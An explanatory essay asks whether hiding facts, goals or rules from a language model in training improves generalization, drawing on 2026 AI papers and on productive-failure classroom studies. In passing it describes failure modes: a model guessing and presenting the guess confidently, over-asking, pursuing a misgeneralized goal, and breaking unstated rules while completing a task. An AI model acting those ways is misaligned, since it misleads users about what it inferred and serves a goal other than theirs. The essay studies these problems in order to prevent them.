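# Does withholding information in training make a model's intended behavior generalize better?

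## What it means to withhold information in training

Withholding information in training means deliberately removing something relevant from a task before giving it to a machine-learning model. The model is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants and "agents" that book, search and write code for users. A designer may remove a fact, a rule, the user's preference or the statement of the goal, and keep the removed piece to score what the model does without it. One reason to do this is to make training more realistic. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that users often leave requirements unsaid because they assume the model shares their context. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that people who use an AI research tool may not know enough about a subject to say precisely what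 they need.

Suppose a user asks a booking assistant for a flight "to Portland on Friday". The United States has a large Portland in Oregon and a smaller one in Maine. The training environment, meaning the software that sets the task, reacts to the assistant's actions and scores the outcome, has a record that this user means Maine, but the assistant is given only the request. After training on thousands of such requests, will the assistant do what users want when it gets quite different ones, or will it have learned to guess a city and present the guess with confidence?

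The model has four broad options, and rewarding each would teach something different. The first is a confident guess, in which the model books Oregon without saying that it filled in missing information. If training rewards only the correct ticket, the guess earns a reward whenever the user meant Oregon, and the model learns which Portland is more common among the training users. It may learn something better, such as reading other bookings for clues, but a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound inference.

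The model can also book a ticket to Portland, Oregon, and tell the user that it assumed they meant that Portland. Rewarding this teaches the model to state its assumptions, which is often enough. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, recommends this approach when a user asks about colleges in Rochester. The model should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction if the user meant another Rochester. If it only asks which Rochester the user meant, the Spec counts that as a mistake. Stating the assumption works less well when the ticket is non-refundable, because the user learns about the assumption after paying. OpenAI wants its models to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question.

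The model can also ask which Portland the user means. Researchers now train models to ask clarifying questions, which are meant to obtain missing information before acting, as a separate skill. But if every question earns a reward, the model learns to over-ask, requesting information that would not change the outcome. For example, it might ask which Portland even when the user has already attached a hotel reservation in Maine.

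Finally, the model can abstain, declining to answer because the request doesn't specify the city. This may be the best response when nobody could say which city is right, but it is mostly unhelpful when the user is there to ask. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of answering under uncertainty, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A designer who wants a model to respect that order has to give each outcome a score, and the sizes of the scores determine which habit scores best.

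### How training turns rewards into habits

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Often each example pairs a request with a good response, and training makes that response more probable. If the person who wrote the responses knew that the user meant Portland, Maine, the examples pair "Portland" with a response about Maine, though nothing in the text supports that reading.

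Reinforcement learning needs no sample response to copy. The model tries responses, the environment gives each one a number, the reward, and training adjusts the model toward responses that earn more. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, state the aim as maximizing the expected reward, which in slightly simplified form reads

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(o, s)\big].$$

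Here $\pi$ is the policy, the model's rule for choosing its output; $s$ is everything the model can see, including the request and any earlier replies; $o$ is the output; and $R$ is the reward. In the flight example, the reward also depends on the true city $h$, which is not part of $s$. Training therefore maximizes the average of $R(o, s, h)$ over all the cities that go with requests that look like $s$. A model can do well on that average without finding out which city this user meant.

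Intended behavior is what the designer or user wants the model to do, including in cases that the training data do not cover. Those cases cause most of the difficulty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that no training process can cover everything, and that a model can produce right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. Suppose that the training users who write "Portland" all live in New England and all mean Maine. A model that has learned to find out what the user means and a model that has learned that Portland is in Maine would book identical tickets until a user in Seattle asked to go to Portland. More generally, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that two goals can produce the same behavior during training but different behavior outside it. When a model then competently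 pursues the wrong goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

Robust generalization is the opposite outcome, in which the model keeps the intended behavior on tasks that differ in kind from those in training. Checking for it requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses tasks from a different source or of a different kind. New flight requests with other city names would prove little, because they share a template with the training set. A better test would be an instruction such as "Send the report to the team" in an office with several teams. This example comes from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which describes a procedure for turning complete workplace and programming tasks into incomplete ones.

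### What a designer can leave out

The flight request leaves out a fact. A designer can also remove other things from the same task, and these gaps look different to the model.

| What the designer withholds | In the flight example | How the gap appears to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the request | Which Portland the user means | Often visible: the word fits two cities |
| The goal, or the reasons for it | The user has to be at a wedding by noon on Saturday | Often invisible: the request reads as complete |
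| The rules of the environment | The employer forbids non-refundable fares | Invisible until an action runs into the rule, and perhaps even then |
| The solution method | How to combine two tickets when no single airline flies the route | Visible as difficulty: the aim is clear and the way to it is not |

Test designers often use finer categories. Pu and colleagues sort removable information into goals, constraints, inputs (which file, which database) and context (which team, what a piece of jargon means). *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses goals, context and constraints, and within each it distinguishes ambiguous information from absent information. These schemes leave out the solution method, which is understandable because users rarely supply one with a request. Training designers, however, can choose whether to show worked solutions or withhold them. Teachers face the same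 choice, and one teaching design that withholds the method at first is productive failure, in which students attempt a hard problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it.

Training can also include a goal but withhold the reason for it. Suppose a user tells a model to book only refundable fares because the date of their surgery may move. If those fares have sold out, knowing the reason helps the model choose an alternative. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In it, the company takes the view that good judgment plus a few well-understood rules tends to generalize better than unexplained constraints. If that is right, withholding reasons tends to make a model generalize worse, even when the instruction itself is complete.

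What a model could learn from a gap depends a good deal on whether the gap is visible. The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification in a narrow sense. An ambiguous request, such as one that says only "Portland", visibly has more than one reading. A request that is underspecified in the paper's narrow sense states the problem clearly but leaves out information needed to solve it, such as the employer's fare rule. Nothing in the request shows that the information is missing, so a model can assume a value without asking or saying that it has done so. The broader term "underspecified task" covers both cases and means a task whose statement is compatible with more than one correct response, or with none.

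To decide which piece to cut, Pu and colleagues have a language model score each candidate at 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales: criticality, whether the task would fail without the piece, and guessability, whether an agent could infer it from context. They then rank the candidates by

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

The destination of a flight plausibly has criticality 1. If a user asks for a flight to Portland and nothing indicates whether they mean Oregon or Maine, guessability might be 0.5, which gives a priority of 0.5. If the user's inbox contains a hotel reservation in Maine, guessability rises to 1 and priority falls to 0. The request is still ambiguous as worded, but the model can resolve it by checking the inbox.

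Removing information from a request can also leave a complete but different task, and this error is easy to miss. For example, removing the ages from a request to find all users between 18 and 34 leaves "find all users," which has a different answer. Pu and colleagues treat such a case as a new task and filter it out. Training on it would do harm, because no model could notice that anything was missing, and a reward tied to the original answer would penalize a model for following the instruction it got.

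### Who has the missing piece, and whether the model can get it

Missing information is recoverable if the learner can obtain it by asking, looking or trying things out, and unrecoverable otherwise. The booking assistant might ask the user, open the user's calendar, or search for Friday flights and find seats to only one of the two cities. OpenAI prefers that its models check context and trusted sources first and ask the user only if doubt remains. But if the environment accepts only one reply and offers no tools, the information missing from the same request becomes unrecoverable.

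Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty becomes blurry and ultimately subjective in conversation. Uncertainty is epistemic when the model lacks knowledge that more information would supply, and aleatoric when the data are unclear and more information would not help. An underspecified question looks aleatoric to a system that must answer at once, but becomes epistemic when the system may ask for clarification. Conversely, uncertainty that seemed epistemic proves aleatoric when further information fails to resolve it. A designer of training is in a slightly better position, because the designer sets much of the boundary by deciding what the environment permits.

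A model that is allowed to ask for missing information may not get it, because the user may not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software engineering, therefore treats whether a question can be answered separately from whether it is important. Users also tire of questions, so the intended behavior is to ask when the value of information, the gain in expected outcome from learning something before acting, outweighs the burden on the user. When the information is unrecoverable, the intended behavior is to state an assumption or abstain, depending on the stakes. A model that has encountered only recoverable gaps in training has not practiced either response.

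It also matters who, besides the designer, has the withheld information. In the simplest setup, only the scoring program has it. The model has nobody to ask or imitate, and the hidden city affects it only through rewards. In a second setup, the information is given to a simulated user, another model that has the full task description and answers the trained model's questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) use this setup for image requests in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They split a complete description into separate details, hide some of them, and rewrite the rest as a natural request. The simulated user has the full description but answers only what the trained model asks.

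The designer can instead give the piece to a teacher, making it privileged information, which is available to the teacher during training but not to the model in use. Penaloza and colleagues use one network as both teacher and student, putting the extra information only into the teacher's input. In this kind of training, called self-distillation, a model learns to match the predictions it makes when shown extra information. The Portland example shows the hazard. A teacher that sees "Maine" has no reason to ask which Portland is meant, so the student sees Maine booked without a question. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, discusses this mismatch between teacher and student as the imitation gap.

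### Two predictions

The optimistic prediction is that withholding information in training makes a model learn to infer the user's intent and recognize what information it lacks. A model that always receives complete instructions can succeed by carrying them out, without considering what the user wants beyond the words. When information is missing, that is no longer enough. If the missing information varies widely across training, no single default keeps working, so reward should favor a general behavior of using every clue to the user's purpose, recognizing when the clues are insufficient, and getting more.

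In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) made an early case for fine-tuning models on ambiguous examples to improve how they generalize when a task is unclear. In their tasks, a model labels sentences by some feature, such as whether an animal appears. The instruction can replace the name of the feature with the words "category withheld", so the model has to work out from labeled examples which of two features counts. This gives the model practice in inferring intent but not in admitting that the evidence is insufficient, because every sentence gets one of two labels.

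A skeptic would predict that withholding information teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible guesses. The designer checks the model's answer against a stored correct one, and a fluent guess from background knowledge will match fairly often. Zhang and colleagues attribute silent guessing to present training methods, which use single exchanges and reward direct answers, implicitly penalizing a pause to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe the resulting failure as committing to one interpretation and giving a confidently wrong answer. On this view, more tasks with missing information simply give the model more practice at guessing. Even a reward for asking can teach a fixed routine. If every task hides exactly three details, the model need only learn to ask three questions. Pranav M R and colleagues vary the number of hidden details from task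 to task to prevent this.

Optimists and skeptics can agree that a model will learn to guess if it isn't allowed to ask and isn't penalized for being wrong, and that it will learn to ask which Portland is meant if asking is rewarded more than guessing. They still disagree about whether a model trained to ask this has learned something about missing information that carries over to other tasks, or only something about Portland.

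Under both the hopeful and the skeptical prediction, the model would score higher on new flight requests, so that score can't decide between them. A more informative test would take two copies of one model, one trained on tasks with gaps and the other on the same tasks complete, and compare them on office or medical requests that neither has practiced. The results would support the hopeful prediction if the copy trained with gaps asked which team should get the report, sent it without asking when the request named the team, and said so when nobody could know the missing information. Its choices should also depend on the evidence, so that swapping a Maine hotel for an Oregon one changes the booking. The results would support the skeptical prediction if that copy did better on flights but filled unfamiliar gaps with likely values as confidently as the other copy, or if it asked questions whether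 or not anything was missing. Only complete requests can reveal that second failure. Zhang and colleagues include them in their benchmark and count a question about one as an error.

An agent can complete a task while breaking a rule that was withheld from it, so Huang and colleagues score task completion separately from compliance with the task's restrictions, including the unstated ones. For example, an assistant that books a trip to the right Portland on a forbidden fare would pass on completion but fail on compliance.

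## When withholding instruction helps students

Schoolteachers, like task designers, sometimes leave out the solution method on purpose, so education researchers have already run experiments much like the ones that would answer the question for models. They take two similar groups of students, explain a method to one group before it solves any problems, let the other group try first, and then test both. The students who tried first have often understood the subject better, but only under fairly specific conditions, including that the teacher eventually explains the method.

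### How a failed attempt becomes a lesson

Since the 2000s, Manu Kapur of ETH Zurich has studied a teaching design called productive failure. Students first attempt a problem that calls for a concept they haven't learned. A teacher then explains the concept by building on what they tried. Kapur and Roll, in *Productive Failure* (2023), illustrate this with a lesson on standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average.

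The lesson begins with three football managers who want to hire the most consistent of three strikers and need a formula for consistency. A table lists each striker's goals for every year from 1988 to 2007. By design, all three strikers average 14 goals a year, with a worst year of 9 and a best year of 19. A student who tries the average or the range gets a three-way tie and has to look at how the goals are spread between those extremes.

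Students then work on the problem alone or in small groups, and the teacher encourages them without giving hints about the mathematics. In Kapur's studies, groups typically produce six or seven solutions. They draw graphs, count the years in which a player scored exactly his average, or add up the changes from one year to the next. The students do make progress, and "failure" here means only that none of the groups found the standard formula.

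Finally, the teacher compares the students' solutions with one another and with the standard one:

$$SD = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of goals in year $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the player's average and $n$ is the number of years. The formula gives about 2.4 for Dave Backhand, 2.6 for Mike Arwen and 3.4 for Ivan Right, so Backhand is the most consistent.

A failed attempt can help explain why the formula looks as it does. For example, a group might add up the changes from year to year, ignoring whether they were rises or falls. Arwen's changes add up to 84 goals. If he had scored the same yearly totals in ascending order, the changes would add up to only 10, although the totals would be no closer together. The standard deviation is the same in both cases because it compares each year with the average, not with the year before. A student who has proposed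 the year-to-year measure has a reason to care about the difference between the two measures.

Kapur and Roll describe the design as delaying information, in contrast to lessons that simply provide or withhold it. By the end, the students have heard the same explanation as a class that started with it. Many other lessons put problem solving before instruction, but not all of them require several solutions or use those solutions in the explanation. This difference matters when researchers argue about which experiments count as tests of productive failure.

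### Three experiments in Singapore

In *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011) ran three experiments with 14- and 15-year-old boys in ninth grade in Singapore. Each experiment compared two existing classes that had the same teacher and had not yet studied standard deviation.

In the first experiment, both classes spent four 55-minute periods on the topic. One class of 35 students received direct instruction. The teacher explained the formula, worked through examples and pointed out common errors, and the students then practiced in groups of three and did homework. The other class of 39 students first spent two periods working without help, in groups of three, on a problem about footballers. They received instruction only in the last two. These students solved fewer practice problems and had no homework.

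The two classes were equally good at calculating a standard deviation afterwards, with average scores of 8.70 and 8.69 out of 10. But on the conceptual questions, which asked them to evaluate flawed measures of spread, the class that had tried first averaged 6.12, about twice the other class's 3.01.

Kapur and Bielaczyc then checked whether students could get the same benefit without inventing anything. In their second experiment, the comparison class spent the first two periods studying and ranking seven solutions by earlier students, which the researchers had rewritten as clear worked examples. In the third, the comparison class had direct instruction from a teacher who also explained ten features of standard deviation that students might otherwise miss, such as why each deviation has to be made positive. The test now included a transfer question in which students had to add points to a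 data set without changing its average or standard deviation.

| Type of question | Tried first vs. direct instruction (74 students) | Tried first vs. studied others' attempts (54 students) | Tried first vs. direct instruction with ten features explained (57 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural: calculate a standard deviation | 8.70 vs. 8.69 | 9.60 vs. 9.43 | 9.50 vs. 9.69 |
| Data analysis: compare two samples | 7.39 vs. 5.97* | 9.83 vs. 9.34 | 9.84 vs. 9.81 |
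| Conceptual: evaluate flawed measures | 6.12 vs. 3.01* | 4.77 vs. 3.44* | 4.44 vs. 3.55* |
| Transfer: extend a data set | not tested | 7.50 vs. 5.08* | 7.89 vs. 7.06 |

*Average scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.*

Better direct instruction removed much of the advantage. When the teacher explained the ten features, the classes did equally well on data analysis, and the difference on the transfer question could have been due to chance. Students who had tried first still did better on the conceptual questions, but those questions suited them because they had just spent two periods producing flawed measures. Kapur and Bielaczyc concede that they can't fully rule out this explanation, but point out that students who studied seven flawed measures still scored lower.

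Another weakness of these experiments is that each condition consisted of a single class. If one class was more curious or got on better with the teacher, its scores would reflect that too. In two studies reported in *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014), Kapur randomly assigned students to attempt the problem before or after instruction, so differences between existing classes can't explain the results. Both orders led to high procedural knowledge, but students who attempted the problem first showed significantly better conceptual understanding and transfer.

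Chowrira, Smith and colleagues (2019) note in *DIY productive failure* that most of the earlier evidence came from lessons that learning scientists had designed and taught. They tested whether the method also works when ordinary instructors design and teach the lessons, using a first-year university biology course. One section of 295 students learned two topics through productive failure, while another of 279 learned them through the course's usual active-learning exercises. Productive failure improved performance even compared with active learning, a more demanding comparison than a plain lecture.

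### How large the average effect is

Experiments use different tests with different scales, so reviewers convert each result to a common unit. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction for sample size:

$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the averages, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. In the Singapore experiment where the teacher explained the ten features, the average conceptual scores differed by 0.89 points and $s$ was about 1.19, so $g$ was about 0.74. In the experiment with ordinary direct instruction, $g$ was about 1.4.

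The average effect across the literature is much lower. In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a $g$ of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) in favor of solving problems first for conceptual knowledge and transfer. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who tried first did better than about 64% of the students who had instruction first. That is a sizable effect for a change in lesson order, though the two groups' scores still overlap heavily. On procedural knowledge, the two orders were practically equal, with a $g$ of −0.03.

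Sinha and Kapur also scored how closely each lesson followed the principles of productive failure, using seven features that included group work, evidence that students produced several solutions, and instruction that built on those solutions. Where lessons followed the principles closely, $g$ ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. Careful design may make the method work better, but the lessons that followed the principles closely came mostly from studies with looser controls. Comparisons of whole classes had on average 77% of the features, compared with 32% for randomized comparisons. In the whole-class studies, the teacher or the materials could differ along with the order of problem solving and instruction, so some of the extra benefit may come from those differences.

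Published studies can also exaggerate an effect if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Sinha and Kapur looked for the usual sign, a shortage of small studies with small effects, and did not find it. They then estimated a true effect of 0.87 using a p-curve, which relies only on the distribution of statistically significant results. This figure is hard to accept as an average for the whole literature, and 0.36 is safer. Publication bias normally makes effects look too large, so correcting for it should not more than double the estimate. When the true effect varies between studies, significant results come disproportionately from the studies in which the teaching method worked best, so a p-curve can overestimate the average.

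Even that number may be somewhat high, because the search covered only articles that cited one of five papers on productive failure. Researchers who compare the order of worked examples and problems for other reasons may not cite any of those papers, and their results have tended to favor instruction first. Kapur was also reviewing his own method. These limitations don't eliminate the effect, but they are a reason to take the critics' experiments seriously.

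### Why trying first might help

Kapur (2014), in *Learning from productive failure*, attributes the benefit to how trying to solve a problem first prepares students for the explanation. The attempt makes them recall what they already know, such as averages and graphs, and discover what they can and can't do with it. This prepares them to notice the important features of the standard method, explain them, and combine them into the new concept. Students who begin with the formula can apply it correctly without considering why it squares the deviations.

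In several of Kapur's studies, students who produced more solutions learned more from the lesson that followed, which fits this account well. Kapur, Saba and Roll (2023), in *Prior math achievement and inventive production predict learning from productive failure*, compared two schools with very different mathematics results. Students at the two schools produced a similar variety of solutions, and the variety a student produced predicted learning better than earlier achievement did. These are correlations, though, and a more persistent student might both produce more solutions and listen better afterwards.

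Experiments that vary who produces the solutions are more convincing. Kapur reports a randomized study in which students who produced their own solutions learned the most, followed by those who studied other people's failed solutions and then those who received direct instruction. This suggests that students benefit from having flawed solutions to compare, and benefit more when they produce those solutions themselves.

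#### Noticing what one doesn't know

The mechanism closest to the question about models is students' awareness of gaps in their knowledge. A student who has tried and failed to measure consistency knows that something is missing and roughly what it would have to do, while one who has just learned the formula and solved every exercise has seen no sign of a gap. The education researchers Katharina Loibl and Nikol Rummel put this idea in the title of a 2014 paper, *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*.

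There is some direct evidence that trying first improves this awareness. In *Exploring mathematics problems prepares children to learn from instruction*, DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson (2012) found that children who explored problems before instruction judged their own competence more accurately. These children also tried more kinds of strategies and paid more attention to the problems' features.

*Designing for Productive Failure in Mathematical Problem Solving* (Kapur and Lee, 2009) reports figures that illustrate such awareness. Two seventh-grade classes in Singapore studied average speed over seven lessons. One class of 37 students worked without help on two long, open-ended problems until the teacher explained the ideas in the final lesson. Groups succeeded in 16% of their attempts at these problems, and individual students succeeded in 11.5% of their attempts at follow-up problems. The students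 were also mostly unsure of their follow-up answers, rating their confidence at an average of 1.22 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The other class, with 38 students, had lectures and regular practice, and its homework scores were between 88% and 100%. But the class that had struggled did better on the final test. It averaged 30.6 out of 32 on standard problems, compared with 28.9 for the lecture class, and 4.4 out of 7 on a complex problem, compared with 2.8. Performance during training was therefore a poor guide to performance afterwards, and a model's training scores could mislead in the same way. The classes practiced different kinds of problems as well as working in a different order, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from the delay.

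Students who notice a gap in their knowledge still need to learn what is missing. Sinha and Kapur (2019), in *When Productive Failure Fails*, draw on Loibl and Rummel's work to argue that the form of the later instruction is crucial. They expect productive failure to fail if the teacher doesn't compare the students' solutions with the standard one. They are less sure how much the order of problem-solving and instruction matters when the teacher does make this comparison.

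#### Whether hints spoil the benefit

If the struggle itself caused the effect, helping students during the attempt should weaken it. Kapur describes an experiment with 109 seventh-graders that seemed to show this. Students who worked without help did better on the final test than students whose teacher gave them hints and clarifying questions, who in turn did only slightly better than students who received direct instruction. When Loibl and Rummel ran a similar comparison in 2013, however, hints improved students' solutions during the attempt but made no significant difference to their final test results.

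A second meta-analysis from Kapur's group, *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), supports the finding of no difference. It compares attempts without help to attempts with scaffolding (hints, prompts or other support). The $g$ was −0.08, very slightly favoring scaffolding, with a 95% interval of −0.20 to 0.04. In a Bayesian analysis, the probability that the difference is smaller than 0.2 was 99%.

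The kind of help may matter more than the amount. In studies for his doctoral thesis, *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction* (2020), Tanmay Sinha gave some students hints that steered them toward good solutions and others hints that steered them toward poor ones. Both groups did better than students without hints, and the group steered toward poor solutions may have gained the most in conceptual understanding and transfer. This result is easier to explain if productive failure works by giving students definite, flawed solutions to compare with the right one, rather than by making them struggle without help. If so, withholding help matters mainly because it lets students produce such solutions, and a teacher can withhold less as long as they still do.

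### The case for explaining first

Many education researchers think beginners should get the explanation at the start. In an influential 2006 article, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark reviewed experiments on teaching with little guidance. They concluded, in a passage Kapur quotes, that with new information "learners should be explicitly shown what to do and how to do it."

Their argument rests on cognitive load theory, which explains learning in terms of the limits of working memory. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about, and it can handle only a few new items at once. A beginner who searches for a solution has to keep track of the goal, the data and each failed idea, which leaves little capacity for learning. Beginners may also remember their mistakes, or become frustrated and give up.

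Experiments on discovery learning, in which students have to find the method themselves, support much of this. Kapur and Bielaczyc cite a well-known study by Klahr and Nigam (2004) in which children had to learn how to design a fair scientific experiment. Those who received direct instruction outperformed those who explored alone without feedback. A 2011 meta-analysis by Alfieri and colleagues similarly found that unassisted discovery often led to weaker learning than guided instruction, while combining exploration with instruction often worked better than either one alone.

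Kapur replies that these results count against leaving students without an explanation, which productive failure doesn't do. He accepts that students rarely discover standard methods by themselves, but he disputes that exploration before an explanation is useless just because exploration alone teaches little. Alfieri and colleagues' results on combined approaches support him on this point.

He also questions what counts as new to a student. Cognitive load theorists agree that working memory is much less limited when people use knowledge they already have. Students who have never seen the formula for standard deviation still know about averages and have some idea of what makes a player consistent, so a problem that draws on this knowledge may be less demanding than it looks.

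#### Two experiments that changed only the order

The more serious challenge comes from experiments that include both phases and still favor explaining first. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, point out that many studies of productive failure changed more than the order of the two phases. Some used different teachers or different tasks for the two groups. Others kept everything else equal, which made the comparison artificial. In Kapur's randomized work, for example, students who already knew the standard method had to spend a long time solving one problem in several ways, which few teachers would ask of them.

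Ashman and colleagues randomly assigned 64 Australian pupils, about ten years old, to two groups. Both groups attended the same 25-minute lesson on energy efficiency. One group spent 15 minutes on a booklet of problems before the lesson and the other did so afterwards, with an unrelated reading task filling the gap. In the problems, pupils had to work out which of several light bulbs was the most efficient from the electrical energy each one used and the light energy it gave out.

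Six days later, the pupils who began with the lesson averaged 24.7 out of 35 on similar problems, compared with 17.6 for those who began with the booklet. On transfer problems, such as one about electric fans, they averaged 11.4 out of 28, compared with 8.3, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 71 pupils, made the problems harder by giving the heat from each bulb, so that pupils had to calculate the light first. This time the group that began with the lesson did significantly better on both kinds of problem. It averaged 31.1 out of 48 on similar problems and 15.2 out of 27 on transfer problems, compared with 21.4 and 10.2 for the other group.

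Ashman and colleagues explain the results by element interactivity, the number of connected pieces of information that a learner must hold in mind at once. They counted eight for the easier problems and twelve for the harder ones, well above the four or fewer they believe working memory can hold. They think trying problems before instruction may help with simple material but not with complex material, though they did not test simple material. Zhang and Sweller (2024) extend the argument to school science in *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, suggesting that the use of investigations should depend on how complex the subject is for the particular students.

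#### How far the two sides disagree

The two sides' results agree for ten-year-olds. In Sinha and Kapur's own meta-analysis, students in second to fifth grade did slightly better with instruction first ($g$ = −0.09). One possible reason is that young children know too little to produce useful attempts, or don't yet know how to check their own work. In *Probing boundary conditions of Productive Failure*, Mazziotti, Rummel and colleagues (2019) describe earlier results with young students as mixed, and note that those studies left out both group work and the comparison between students' solutions and the standard one.

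Defenders of productive failure emphasize whether instruction builds on students' own solutions. In their 2019 review, Sinha and Kapur examined 60 comparisons between having students try problems first and giving them instruction first. Trying first did better in 36, instruction first did better in 7, and 17 showed no significant difference. The instruction built on students' own solutions in 23 of the 36 comparisons that favored trying first, 6 of the 17 with no significant difference, and none of the 7 that favored instruction first. The experiments by Ashman and colleagues fit this pattern, since the teacher discussed a common mistake but did not work from the pupils' own attempts.

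This is a reasonable defense, but it would be stronger if someone had classified the lessons without knowing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to find a missing feature in each failed study. The opposing explanation has a similar problem. As *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples* (2025) observes, researchers tend to assume that cognitive load fell whenever they see better learning, so they can't use the lower load to explain the learning. Ashman and colleagues partly avoid this by counting the elements in their problems, though the count also depends on what each learner already knows.

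Chen and Kalyuga (2020), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*, treat the disagreement as a question of which conditions favor each order, which seems right. A randomized experiment with older students would settle more of the disagreement if it followed all the principles of productive failure and used both simple and complex material. If problem-solving first helped with both, complexity would not explain the conflicting results. If it helped only with the simple material, Ashman and colleagues would be right that the method has limits even when teachers apply it well.

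### When productive failure works

The evidence points to a set of conditions, some of which rest on better support than others.

- **Students can make a start.** Kapur and Roll recommend problems that allow several approaches and need little calculation. The knowledge that students recall has to be relevant, a condition that *Rethinking pre-training*, an article on preparing learners for complex material, also stresses.
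- **Students can see that a solution falls short.** The teacher gives no verdict during the attempt, so the problem has to reveal the failure, as the three-way tie between the strikers does. Sinha and Kapur's 2019 review lists the absence of such feedback as a reason for failure.
- **An explanation follows soon and uses the attempts.** In the 2019 review, most of the successes used the students' attempts in the explanation, and none of the defeats did. The same was true of group work, although Kapur and Roll report that students can also benefit when they work alone. Long gaps between the attempt and the explanation also seem to do harm.
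- **The aim is to understand a concept.** Trying first brings no advantage for fluency in a procedure. Kapur and Roll advise teachers to use the method for only three to five important ideas in a semester.
- **Students are old enough.** The benefits appear from about sixth grade. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and physics, so the method's value in other subjects is uncertain.
- **Students can afford to be wrong.** Kapur and Roll want teachers to treat every answer that a student can explain as a good answer. Students who mainly want to look competent may otherwise stop trying when a problem is hard.

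### What could carry over to models

The explanations for the classroom results may not apply to a language model, because it doesn't have a ten-year-old's working memory or a teenager's fear of embarrassment. The structure of the lessons is a better guide. Productive failure states the goal, withholds only the method, always provides the answer afterwards, and does not grade the first attempt. Training that hides information from a model often differs in all of these respects.

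The nearest equivalent in model training would be a model that attempts a task and then learns from a teacher that can see the solution. Reinforcement learning in which only the scoring program has the hidden information is closer to unassisted discovery. The model receives a low score, but no explanation of what was missing and no comparison with a better attempt. The classroom evidence gives little reason to expect this kind of training to work well.

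Grading may be an even more important difference. The students weren't penalized for inventing poor measures of consistency, and they were tested only after the explanation. In reinforcement learning, the attempt itself is scored, so even a lucky guess is rewarded. A designer who wanted to copy productive failure would leave the first attempt unscored and reward what the model does after seeing the explanation.

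The classroom tests also measure something narrower than robust generalization. In one of Kapur's studies, with 133 students, the transfer question required normalization, a way of comparing scores from different scales. The lessons had not covered normalization, but it is still statistics, so the students had a smaller step to make than a model going from flight bookings to medical requests. They also took the test the day after the lessons ended.

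These students also had all the facts they needed in the table of goals, and lacked only a way to use it. They earned no credit on the tests for asking for more data or for saying that the data could not settle the question. Students may well have become more aware of gaps in their own understanding, but noticing that a request leaves out a fact is a different skill. Only one study in the 2021 meta-analysis separately tested whether students had learned what a concept does not include and which procedures don't work.

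Sinha and Kapur found a small advantage for instruction first when the lesson taught a general skill, such as changing only one variable at a time in an experiment. Few studies have tested this, so the finding is tentative. Noticing missing information is also a general skill, useful in every subject. If the finding held for models, a designer would do better to tell a model to check for missing information than to hope it picks up the habit from incomplete tasks.

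One explanation for this result is that students who explore without instruction may misunderstand the purpose of the exercise. Sinha and Kapur cite work by Chase and Klahr (2017) on children who are supposed to find out whether a variable affects an outcome. Some of them may instead try to produce the best outcome, as an engineer would. Both aims can lead to sensible-looking experiments, and the children can't tell from the task which one the teacher has in mind.

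## Training data that fit more than one goal

If a designer withholds the goal, the model has to learn it from training examples, which often fit more than one goal. The model is then in much the same position as the children who couldn't tell which goal their teacher had in mind.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with a program that learns to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A program can therefore label every photograph correctly by recognizing either the animal or the ground.

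| Photograph | Number in training | Label if the program goes by the animal | Label if the program goes by the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 100 | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | 100 | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | 0 | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | 0 | Camel | Cow |

Testing the program on other photographs from the same collection wouldn't reveal which rule it had learned, because those also show cows on grass and camels on sand. Testing it on a single photograph of a cow on sand would reveal it. But adding that photograph to the training set would only weakly discourage the program from judging by the ground, because that rule would still get 200 of 201 photographs right.

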